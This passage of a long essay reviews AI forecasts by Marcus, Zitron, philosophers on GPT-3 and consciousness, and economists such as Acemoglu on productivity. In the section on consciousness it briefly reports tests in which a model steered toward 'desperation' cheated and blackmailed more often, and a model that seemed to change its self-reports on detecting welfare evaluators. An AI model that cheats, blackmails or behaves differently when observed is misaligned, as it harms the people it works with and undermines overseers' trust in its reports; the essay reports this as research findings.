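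He was somewhat reassured that the two graders, though they differed on borderline cases, agreed on the groups of claims with the clearest verdicts, such as those about security weaknesses and an AI bubble. But their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each grader gets 20% of yes-or-no claims wrong. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so an agreed verdict is wrong about 6% of the time. If they always err together, it is wrong 20% of the time. Both graders are models that learned from much the same internet, so the true rate is probably somewhere in between. One commenter pointed out that reasons to distrust the grades also support Marcus's case that such models are unreliable.

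A worse problem is that the dataset counts every claim equally, though people read Marcus for his bold ones. When he said of a faulty AI-generated image that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand, the models marked the claim as supported. Someone who gets 90 obvious claims right but only 2 of 10 bold ones scores 92%.

### Did the symbols win?

After Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became a great success, its source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus pointed to a central 3,167-line file containing IF-THEN rules with 486 branches, and argued that these rules were classical symbolic AI. He concluded that Anthropic had done what he had been recommending for 25 years, and called it "massive vindication for me personally". He had made a similar claim in 2025 about o3 and Grok 4, which can write and run code, in *How o3 and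 Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, an essay that survives on neonvagabond.xyz.

Marcus already held this position in 2018, when he wrote that deep learning should be one tool among many, like a power screwdriver in a box that also holds hammers and pliers. But his definition of a hybrid has become very broad. A reader of the April post remarked that OpenAI was already filtering GPT-3's output with simple text matching. If IF-THEN rules around a network make a system neurosymbolic, then GPT-3 as people used it was neurosymbolic in 2020, when Marcus was using it to show what neural networks lacked. Under that definition, no commercial product could be evidence against his view, because they all contain ordinary code.

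Who writes the symbols also matters. The founders of symbolic AI expected people to write the rules of reasoning. In a coding agent, people or other AI systems write the rules that manage the work, but the language model decides what to try and writes most of the programs it runs. One commenter in the Hacker News thread argued that such agents are the neurosymbolic systems Marcus had asked for, but with a language model at the core solving the problems and ordinary code checking its work and giving it tools.

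Mathematics comes close to providing a cleaner test, in which the models work without tools. AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, and those from OpenAI and Google worked in ordinary language without a proof checker (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Cal Newport supplies most of the analysis in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, published in Marcus's newsletter. Newport thought the main technical news was that the model had managed a systematic search by reasoning in text, without the elaborate scaffolding that earlier tools needed. This is evidence against Marcus's thesis. Marcus added the fair objection that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many prompts it had tried and how many had failed, so the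 success rate was unknown.

Proof checkers have nevertheless become important. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He added that Claude had needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, the proof checker Lean, and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing. He doubted that AI could have done it alone. If the judges of the Brundage bet agree, the proof will not meet the condition of "little or no human involvement". OpenAI's mathematical results from October might come closer to meeting it. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*,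 Marcus (2026) wrote that they could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean with no wider application, and that OpenAI had published too little about its method for anyone to tell.

Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, also sees value in combining the two approaches. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he said that companies now see combining machine learning's insights with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence.

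Marcus likened the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, a brute-force success that did not carry over to much else. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude Code, which Marcus had praised seven months earlier, runs on the same family of models that Alpöge used. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought it highly unlikely that brute force explained another result from that summer, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

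Marcus has a better argument in the same post. He predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields, because a computer can check a proof but not a business plan. This is his most useful forecast, since it covers where progress would be fast as well as where it would be slow, and it has largely proved correct. It also explains why he was so wrong about mathematics in 2023. He treated errors in multiplication as inherent to the networks, but engineers were able to reward the networks for millions of correct answers.

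### Zitron and the dying company

Marcus sometimes cites Zitron on the industry's finances, and both think the AI companies' spending makes no economic sense. Dan Luu, a programmer known for long, careful blog posts, reviewed Zitron's record in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu had earlier reviewed forecasts by technological optimists such as Kurzweil and found them mostly wrong too.

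In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow either, so they were forcing AI into everything out of desperation. Luu examined this argument in detail and compared it with the companies' results.

| Company | Revenue 2023 | Revenue 2025 | Operating profit 2023 | Operating profit 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
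|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | $47 billion | $83 billion | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | $84 billion | $129 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | $101 billion | $143 billion | 18% |

Zitron had relied on an outside firm's estimate that fewer people were using Facebook, but most other estimates and Meta's own figures showed growth. Meta's profit grew 10% in early 2026, more slowly than its revenue, but the company was far from dying.

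Other forecasts by Zitron failed just as clearly. He said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million by the end of 2025. He argued that the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, implying that it could not get even $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He called one of OpenAI's forecasts so egregious that he was surprised it wasn't a financial crime, but OpenAI has met it so far. In 2024 he also thought that hallucinations would never become much rarer.

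Luu thought Zitron's reasoning was a bigger problem than the failed forecasts themselves, but he also objected to Zitron's certainty. He thought the wording implied a probability of 99.9999% or so, and that nobody should ever get such a forecast wrong. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability somebody gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so a lower score is better. Somebody who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Somebody who is always certain scores 0 when right and 1 when wrong, and so does worse than that if more than a quarter of the forecasts fail.

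The audit has weaknesses, and Luu admits several. He had ChatGPT list the predictions and then read the posts, so he may have missed some successes. He left out claims that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true. For example, a critic on Reddit had counted OpenAI's survival as a failed prediction, but Luu found that Zitron had said the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu gave him neither blame nor credit, because the same is true of almost any company that spends more than it earns. Goldblatt's graders kept Marcus's obvious claims, while Luu left out Zitron's. Including such claims makes a record look better, so the two results cannot be compared.

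Luu quotes no reply from Zitron to the audit, but he reprints an earlier Reddit comment in which Zitron said that some people dislike him because his work is "thorough, which is frustrating for people that do not do thorough work". The journalist Timothy B. Lee had checked Zitron's spreadsheet estimating Anthropic's 2025 revenue and found that it left out ten days of February, counted ten days of March twice and treated two autumn months as one. The company's figures, which Zitron had found suspicious, made sense once Lee corrected these errors.

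Zitron's readers have defended him by arguing that he is only early, one of the excuses on Tetlock's list. That may turn out to be true of a financial crash, but it cannot apply to his January 2026 statement that models were basically the same as a year earlier, because that was a claim about the past. By the middle of 2026 he had conceded limited improvements.

The financial question is still open. In May 2026 Marcus doubted that Anthropic's first profitable quarter would lead to others, because the company was getting a temporary discount on computing. He was right about the next quarter, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, the models would still exist and people would still use them, so a crash would not make the forecasts about what AI can do correct. Zitron's predictions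 have become harder to check. He wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", while standing by the prediction he had just made, and Luu found far fewer dates in what he wrote afterwards.

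## Philosophers on GPT-3 and its successors

Marcus and Zitron have published so much that a reader can find almost anything in their records to praise or mock. Philosophers offer a clearer baseline because nine of them wrote short essays about GPT-3 at the same time for Daily Nous, a philosophy news site. *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020) appeared on 30 July 2020, two months after OpenAI described the model and more than two years before ChatGPT.

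### Nine essays

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, is known for asking why brain activity is accompanied by conscious experience. He did his doctorate in Hofstadter's laboratory, where Melanie Mitchell spent years writing Copycat, a program that solved letter puzzles such as changing ABC to ABD. GPT-3 did reasonably well on the same puzzles without being prepared for them, though not as well as Copycat. Chalmers saw hints of general intelligence in GPT-3 and "a potential mindless path" to human-level AI, since a program that only learns to predict words needs some general abilities to do it really well. He still thought human-level AI was probably decades away. He was open to GPT-3 being conscious, as he was to a worm with 302 neurons, but he did not think it looked much like an agent and compared it to a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents.

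Shannon Vallor, at the University of Edinburgh, thought that making GPT-3 bigger was irrelevant to whether it could understand. She saw understanding as a lifelong labour of building and repairing a shared world with other people, whereas GPT-3 started afresh with every prompt. She cited an essay on whether AI can be conscious in which GPT-3 reversed its position every few sentences, and she predicted that its next, more powerful version would fail in the same way.

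That example soon became outdated, since GPT-4 could maintain one position throughout an essay. Vallor can reply that this is not the social labour she meant. She kept her conclusion in *The AI Mirror* (2024), which compares AI systems to mirrors because they reflect human thought without thinking.

Regina Rini, at York University, called GPT-3 a statistical abstraction of what millions of people had written. She expected its descendants to fill online conversation until people no longer bothered to check whether they were talking to a person or a "statistical parrot". Justin Khoo, at MIT, also wrote that bots speak only as parrots do. He concluded that free speech does not protect bots and that governments should regulate them.

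Henry Shevlin, at Cambridge, used GPT-3 to interview an imitation of the dead novelist Terry Pratchett. It told him that it was scared and wanted help. He felt a twinge of obligation, although he was sure he was not talking to "a mind in any meaningful sense". He predicted that people would form lasting attachments to such systems and might demand rights for them.

Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, taught GPT-3 a rule from a language she had just made up. She could not say whether it had generalised or had recombined patterns it had already seen, and she began to doubt that anyone could easily tell the two apart. She asked philosophers to predict what such models could and could not do. Vallor's essay came closest to making such predictions.

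A reader made one of the most useful forecasts in the comments, warning that software would soon write essays good enough for a B at almost no cost, so teachers should consider abandoning the take-home essay. Shevlin had given instructors a similar warning, and neither warning depended on a theory of understanding.

### How many feet fit in a shoe?

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Massimo Chiriatti, of IBM Italy, tested the model the same year. Their paper, *GPT-3*, begins with a mown lawn: you can't tell by looking at it whether Alice or a robot cut it. Likewise, you can't tell from the answer "4" who added two and two. But answering a question such as "How many feet can you fit in a shoe?" takes some grasp of shoes, so they thought the answer might give a machine away. Floridi had seen people ignore this difference when he was a judge in a 2014 Turing test, in which judges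 converse by text and guess which partner is a machine. A journalist asked "Do you like ice-cream?", which a program could answer by tossing a coin.

Floridi and Chiriatti ran three tests on GPT-3. It solved x + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 as the solution of x + 40000 = 100000. Asked how many feet fit in a shoe, it produced irrelevant text. Asked what it thought about black people, it repeated racist stereotypes. Floridi and Chiriatti judged GPT-3 to be about as intelligent and conscious as "an old typewriter" and called the idea that it was a step toward general intelligence "uninformed science fiction".

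Later models pass the first two tests. They can subtract 40,000 from 100,000, and some can prove open conjectures. Chatbots now answer the shoe question easily. Even in 2020, the tests may have understated GPT-3's abilities. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to the article, argues that Floridi and Chiriatti had set them up badly.

Later models, which companies trained on human ratings, usually refuse to produce racist remarks. But Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that such models still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs when only the dialect hinted at the speaker's race.

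None of this undermines Floridi's main thesis, which is that engineers are separating the ability to solve problems from the need to be intelligent. He and Chiriatti wrote that nobody knew how far this separation could go. In 2023 Floridi applied the thesis to ChatGPT in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, which lists the model's invented references, failures in simple logic and trouble with the numbers in crochet patterns. He used the same phrase again in the title of a 2025 paper. On his view, a later model that made none of these mistakes would be a more capable agent but still have no intelligence.

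The thesis can absorb any success, but Floridi and Chiriatti's use of the tests cannot. They held that failing the questions disqualifies a machine from being intelligent, while passing does not qualify it. Probability does not let a test count in only one direction. Let I mean "the machine is intelligent". Then

$$P(I) = P(I \mid \text{pass})\,P(\text{pass}) + P(I \mid \text{fail})\,P(\text{fail})$$

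If failure rules out intelligence, the last term is zero, and so

$$P(I \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{pass})}$$

If an intelligent machine is sure to pass, then a pass raises the probability that the machine is intelligent, unless it was certain to pass anyway. Someone who gave intelligence a 5% chance and a pass a 50% chance must move to 10% after a pass. The philosophers were right that passing doesn't prove intelligence, but it is still some evidence for it. When a pass was not certain, it is no evidence only if the starting probability was exactly zero, and then no test result could have changed that probability.

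### The room and the parrot

In 1980 John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, described a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shape, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer also handles symbols only by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand no Chinese. He accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he thought it would need whatever it is in brains that produces thought, as well as a program.

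No performance can refute Searle's Chinese room argument, because the thought experiment assumes that the room answers perfectly. Good answers are equally likely whether or not the room understands, so they are not evidence either way. The same is true of bad answers, so GPT-3's blunders did not support Searle. An opponent has to dispute a step in the reasoning, such as the inference that the system does not understand Chinese because the man does not.

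The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, much of which concerns the cost of large models and the prejudices in their training text. They wrote that a language model strings together pieces of language from its training text according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to meaning, and that the reader supplies whatever sense the result makes. Rini and Khoo had also used the image of a parrot a year earlier.

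Some forms of this argument did make checkable predictions. In a 2020 paper that a Daily Nous reader recommended in the comments on the essays, Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages, and begins to impersonate one of them. The impersonation fails when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks what to do with some sticks, because the octopus knows nothing of bears or sticks. Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It could not, and they argued that no model trained purely on text could. By the time the paper appeared at a conference that July, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which could add two-digit numbers almost without error.

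The idea that a model only recombines what it has seen also implies that it should fail on anything truly new. Askell's invented language was slight evidence against that, and the proofs of 2026 are much stronger. But if meaning requires a connection to the world that text alone can't provide, test scores have no bearing on the parrot argument's claim about meaning, just as they have none on Searle's Chinese room argument.

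Chalmers replied to the parrot argument that a network may predict text better by forming a model of what the text describes. LeCun's example of the table can be answered in much the same way. Chalmers compared this to natural selection, which rewards only reproduction and yet produced animals that see and fly. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) treats whether networks form such models as an empirical question and cites a network that appeared to track the Othello board.

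### A view that no evidence could move

A defender of Searle can call this immunity a strength. Searle's argument is about what programs and understanding are, and if it is sound, it should survive every test, as a proof about triangles survives every measurement. He never had to withdraw an example, whereas Chomsky and his co-authors chose a sentence that ChatGPT then explained correctly. The argument also keeps people from treating a chatbot's talk about its feelings as proof that it has them. Engineers train chatbots on human writing, so a chatbot will talk about its feelings in a human way whether or not it has any. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, gives this "mimicry argument" a chapter in *AI and Consciousness* (2026).

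A person with an immovable view that machines cannot understand would hold it just as firmly if it were false. That person could not tell GPT-3 from a future program that really does understand. The same reasoning could also cast doubt on whether other people understand, since people judge this mostly by what others say and do. Alan Turing made this point in 1950 in reply to a surgeon who would not accept that a machine could think until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing argued that nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks by that standard. There is also a moral risk, because someone who rules out machine suffering in advance would never discover it.

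Both answers have merit, and which one applies depends on how a person uses the view. The view is defensible as a claim about concepts if its holder doesn't treat machines' mistakes as support for it. But anyone who cited the shoe question as evidence in 2020 has to count the correct answer as evidence now. A holder can also point to evidence other than performance. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), for example, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to belong to life than to computation. Research on living things could strengthen or weaken that claim, even if conversations with chatbots could not.

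### Six things that language models might lack

Chalmers, by contrast, listed what would change his mind. He first gave his paper as a talk on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That June, Google engineer Blake Lemoine had said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, largely because it produced text saying so. Chalmers thought this was poor evidence. When someone added the word "not" to Lemoine's leading question and put it to GPT-3, some of the answers were that GPT-3 was not sentient.

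By consciousness Chalmers means subjective experience, which a mouse probably has and a water bottle does not. He asked anyone who denied it to language models to name a feature that the models lack and that consciousness probably requires. He examined six:

- Biology. Some philosophers think only living tissue, or the brain's particular electrochemistry, can produce consciousness. Chalmers disagrees.
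- Senses and a body. He thought a mind without them could still have conscious thoughts, about mathematics for instance.
- Models of the world and of itself. He thought the models' knowledge of their own reasoning was especially poor.
- Recurrent processing, in which signals loop back, as they do in brains. Language models have only the weak loop of rereading their own output, which came up in the dispute over Hofstadter's theory.
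- A global workspace, a central store of limited size that makes selected information available to the rest of the system.
- Unified agency, meaning stable goals and beliefs in place of a chameleon's many personas.

For illustration, he gave each feature at least a one-in-three chance of being necessary. If the six are independent, the chance that none of them is necessary is at most

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^6 = \tfrac{64}{729} \approx 9\%$$

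Chalmers put the chance that the models of the time were conscious at under 10%, and warned against taking the number seriously. The figure depends heavily on treating the six possible requirements for consciousness as independent. If they were all met or all unmet together, the same one-in-three chance of each ruling out consciousness would give 67%. Chalmers acknowledged that links between the requirements push the figure up and that requirements nobody has thought of push it down.

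David Chalmers thought later systems were more likely to be conscious. He thought it reasonable to give a better than 50% chance that within a decade engineers would build sophisticated systems with every feature he considered relevant to consciousness except biology, and at least a 50% chance that such systems, if built, would be conscious. Together, these estimates imply at least a 25% chance of conscious systems by about 2032. In an afterword from July 2023, he wrote that GPT-4 had not changed his analysis, but that progress had been faster than expected and his predictions might be conservative.

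Anyone who accepts Chalmers's list of six features can use it to update their estimate of whether a system is conscious. Using his figures, a system that has senses but lacks the other five features would have a 13% chance of being conscious. Adding unified agency raises that to 20%, and adding good models of the world and itself raises it to 30%. Chalmers has not endorsed these percentages, but his method implies them.

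### Where they stand in 2026

In *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, a June 2026 podcast interview, the journalist Chris Hayes and Chalmers agree that some of the obstacles to AI consciousness are falling (Hayes and Chalmers 2026). Chalmers said that many models now process images and sound, so nobody can still say they lack sensory processing, and that agents plan far ahead. He gave no new probability. He said the consensus for today's systems was "most likely not" and that nobody knew. He was tentatively inclined to think that future systems as intelligent as the best people would be conscious. As a student he would have said that human-level AI might take a hundred years, and he admitted that it had come much faster than he expected.

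Chalmers also said that when he was a student, everyone would have given a machine that passed the Turing test a very good chance of being conscious. One model has now been taken for the human in 74% of five-minute conversations, though the judges were ordinary internet users, and an expert with two hours would probably be better at telling them apart. Yet few people count this as evidence of consciousness, because imitation explains it. That is a fair reason to raise one's estimate only slightly, but Chalmers pointed out that science can also explain much of what people do without mentioning consciousness. In papers from 2026 summarised in Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, he argues that no available test can settle the matter and that the evidence on both sides is weak.

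Chalmers's view of agency has moved further. In a May lecture, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argued that people who use a chatbot are talking to something that is at least a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense when we assume it has the belief, whether or not it really does. In 2020 he predicted that GPT-3 and its successors would force philosophers to take apart and rebuild concepts like understanding, and he is now doing this himself.

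Shevlin changed his mind more than Chalmers did. In 2020 he denied that GPT-3 was a mind in any meaningful sense. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which he co-wrote, defends ordinary talk of what chatbots know, believe and want as a reasonable starting point that later evidence could overturn, but advises more caution about consciousness. In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins announced that three days of conversation had convinced him that Claude was conscious. Marcus and Seth disagreed, and Seth accused Dawkins of arguing from personal incredulity. According to the newsletter, Shevlin said that certainty in the other direction was dogmatism rather than scientific consensus.

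Shevlin has also helped to develop a method that gives a probability rather than a definite answer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness into five levels according to what each theory treats as decisive, from outward behaviour to an organism's relation to its environment. It examines current systems for signs of each and combines the results into a single probability, weighted by how plausible each theory is. The method is a more elaborate version of Chalmers's calculation, which combined six probabilities of one-third.

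Shevlin's forecast about attachment has come true. Chalmers told Hayes that he gets several emails a day from people convinced they have met a conscious mind in a chatbot. A speaker on the podcast Conspicuous Cognition expects the trend to continue but said it could reverse if people get used to these tools and stop thinking that they have minds.

Askell wrote in 2020 that asking too early what would indicate sentience in a machine would probably do little harm, but asking too late could do a lot. She now works at Anthropic, which publishes assessments of its models' welfare and says it cannot rule out that one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, matters morally for its own sake. Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns of activity inside another model that correspond to emotions and affect what it does. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat and blackmail more often in tests,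 though the researchers do not claim that it feels anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that a later model appeared markedly happier once it detected that the welfare team was asking, which is a good reason to distrust models' reports about themselves.

Agreement on whether AI is conscious is no closer. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* that Thomas Nagel, whose question "What is it like to be a bat?" gave Chalmers his definition of consciousness, dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots. On 1 December the neuroscientist Steve Fleming called two claims equally dubious: that AI is obviously not conscious, and that it probably already is. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) took that autumn's mathematics as a reason to study the machines' psychology, which can be done without settling whether they are conscious.

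### Counterfeit people

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, thought the urgent danger was "counterfeit people", programs that pass for human beings in conversation. In The Atlantic in May 2023, he argued that they would destroy trust between people, just as counterfeit money makes people stop trusting real notes, and with it the informed public that democracy needs. He wanted governments to punish those who make such fakes or pass them on, and companies to mark their systems' output, much as banknotes carry a pattern that copiers recognise.

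The warning holds whether or not the programs understand anything, which suited Dennett, who had opposed Searle for decades. He held, roughly, that a system has beliefs when others can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. People automatically make this assumption about anything that talks, and a counterfeit person exploits the habit. Shevlin had himself felt inclined to make this assumption when the imitation Pratchett asked for help.

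Dennett had already seen a language model imitate him. Schwitzgebel and two colleagues had trained GPT-3 further on his writings, then asked both Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions. Experts on Dennett tried to pick his answer from a set that also contained four of the model's. They succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing. Floridi and Chiriatti had compared GPT-3 to a typewriter.

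Dennett died in April 2024. Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025) describes a symposium in his honour, where most of the experts agreed that conscious AI would not be a good thing. His own remedy, a mark like the one on banknotes, looks harder to apply than it did in 2023. Marking banknotes works because the few companies that make copiers cooperate, but anyone can download an open language model and run it without the mark. Hayes told Chalmers that he had found himself asking a customer service chat whether it was a real person.

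## Economists on productivity, jobs and growth

Economists can ask whether using a language model costs less than employing a person without deciding whether the model understands anything. Many of them agreed that the models had become surprisingly capable but still forecast modest effects on output and jobs. These two views are compatible, though people in the AI industry often saw the forecasts as denial.

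### From a good answer to a richer country

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a test of whether AI can do professional work. Experts with about fourteen years' experience wrote tasks that took a person seven hours on average, then compared AI systems' answers with those of human professionals. On 220 tasks, they rated the answers of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than the professionals' answers 83% of the time.

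A company that believes this result still has to give the system the right files, check its work, retrain staff and satisfy its lawyers. In a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab at Yale, gave two examples of how long this can take. Many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them, and companies adopted videoconferencing widely only when a pandemic forced them to.

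Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, uses the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program that could transcribe speech with 95% accuracy by 1997. Consumers got little from it for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems, he wrote in a July 2026 essay that appears in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026).

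Arithmetic also limits the gains. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does two of them instantly. The worker now finishes in eight hours and can produce 25% more. In general, if AI does a share s of the work in no time and the rest takes as long as before, output per worker rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Doubling output requires AI to take over half the work. Quadrupling it, which Karnofsky needs to win his bet with Caplan, requires AI to take over three-quarters. AI could therefore be very good at writing and programming while most of the economy was still held back by the pace of builders, nurses and courts. The formula is also encouraging for people who expect rapid growth, because each additional hour of work that AI takes over adds more to output than the one before.

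### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu turned this kind of reasoning into a forecast. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in April 2024, he relied on a result called Hulten's theorem. If some tasks become cheaper, the economy's gain is roughly those tasks' share of the economy times the saving on each. The gain he wanted was in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He calculated it as

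$$\Delta \text{TFP} = \text{share exposed} \times \text{share profitable} \times \text{cost saving}$$

and took the inputs from other people's research:

- **Exposed tasks: 19.9%.** Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had estimated which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Acemoglu weighted the tasks by their importance in the economy.
- **Profitable to automate within ten years: 23%.** This came from a study of computer vision, which found that for most of the tasks a machine could do by sight, employing people was still cheaper.
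- **Average cost saving: 14.4%.** In two experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, AI saved an average of about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, so the saving on the total is about half as large.

Multiplying the first two gives 4.6% of tasks, and multiplying again gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. The first draft, which Tyler Cowen discussed in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71%. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was too high, because the experiments used tasks with a clear right answer, which are easy for AI to learn. If a quarter of the tasks are hard and AI saves only a quarter as much on them, the gain falls to about 0.53%, close to his own lower estimate. For comparison, American productivity has grown about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know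 about the economics of AI?*

Because the forecast is a product, doubling any one input doubles the answer.

| Inputs | Gain over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| Any one doubled | 1.3% | 0.13 points |
| Any two doubled | 2.6% | 0.26 points |
| All three doubled | 5.3% | 0.52 points |

The doubled values would mean that AI can help with 40% of tasks, that companies find it profitable on 46% of those, and that it cuts costs by 29%. None of these is absurd, and together they make the forecast eight times as large. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Their middle estimate, also from 2024, was about 0.7 points of extra growth a year, ten times Acemoglu's.

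The 23% is the weakest input, because Acemoglu borrowed it from research on a different technology. The 19.9% matters more for anyone who expects a transformation. If companies automated every exposed task and no longer needed any labour for them, the saving would be a little over half of 19.9%, or about 10.6%, which is roughly one percentage point of growth a year for a decade. (Hulten's theorem is meant for small changes, so this is only a rough limit.) Rapid growth is therefore impossible in the model unless AI becomes able to do many more tasks than the researchers listed in 2023. Since then, capabilities have improved faster than Acemoglu expected.

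The forecast also leaves out gains from new products and new kinds of work. Acemoglu discusses these in the paper, and in his other research they are the main reason past automation didn't impoverish workers. The economics blogger Noah Smith objected that Acemoglu had reached his low number by "arbitrarily assuming away parts of his own model". The omission is defensible if nobody yet knows what the new work will be, but it means the 0.66% covers what AI saves on existing tasks, which is only part of what it adds to the economy.

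### What Acemoglu changed in 2026

Acemoglu kept to his forecast through the spring of 2026. In April he said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (Hemmadi 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In May he discussed agents, apps and technology companies' hiring of economists in an interview with MIT Technology Review (MIT Stone Center 2026, *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist*).

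On 21 June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu still estimated AI would raise productivity by about 0.55% over the decade, with 5% of tasks profitably automated. Acemoglu called about 80% of the public discussion of AI brainless, by which he meant speculative. He also said that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and he doubted that AI was near it.

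Three weeks later, on 14 July, he told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration of AI around the turn of the year had surprised him. He thought agents were much better at programming and other simple mental work. He still considered Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's suggestion that AI would do half of entry-level jobs within a couple of years unrealistic, but he said AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years.

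That looks like double the 5% he had given in June, when he was talking about what companies would find profitable. The 10% makes more sense as a forecast of actual use than as an estimate of what AI can do, because he had already estimated in his 2024 model that AI could help with 20% of tasks. In his formula, the 10% would raise the productivity gain from 0.66% to about 1.4%.

The next day, Acemoglu recorded Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), in which Cowen asked whether he wanted to revise his estimates. Acemoglu said he would keep the paper's general argument but change the numbers. Models had improved faster than he had expected in 2024, while the applications that ordinary businesses need had developed "pretty sluggishly". He said agents might help people build those applications within two or three years, which would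 be a game-changer, but he expected their development to remain slow. He would revise the forecast up "a little bit, but not radically", which is consistent with a move from 0.66% to 1.4%.

In his essay that July, however, he used a lower figure, writing that AI would fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. The two figures can be reconciled, because AI may do part of many jobs but all of only a few. Still, a reader who saw only one figure would get a different idea of how far his views had moved, depending on which one it was.

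Acemoglu has moved further on capabilities. In August, Lichtenberg quoted him as saying that people must have their heads in the sand to think AI is still a stochastic parrot (*Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, 2026). He also praised the way AI was producing mathematical proofs. In October, he granted that the models had impressive capabilities but suggested that the laboratories might be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence" (Gans, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, 2026).

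Acemoglu's change of view counts as an update by the strictest standard because he gave numbers before and after, named the evidence, and said which part of his reasoning it affected. His very small forecast changed by about a factor of two.

### Signing "We Must Act Now"

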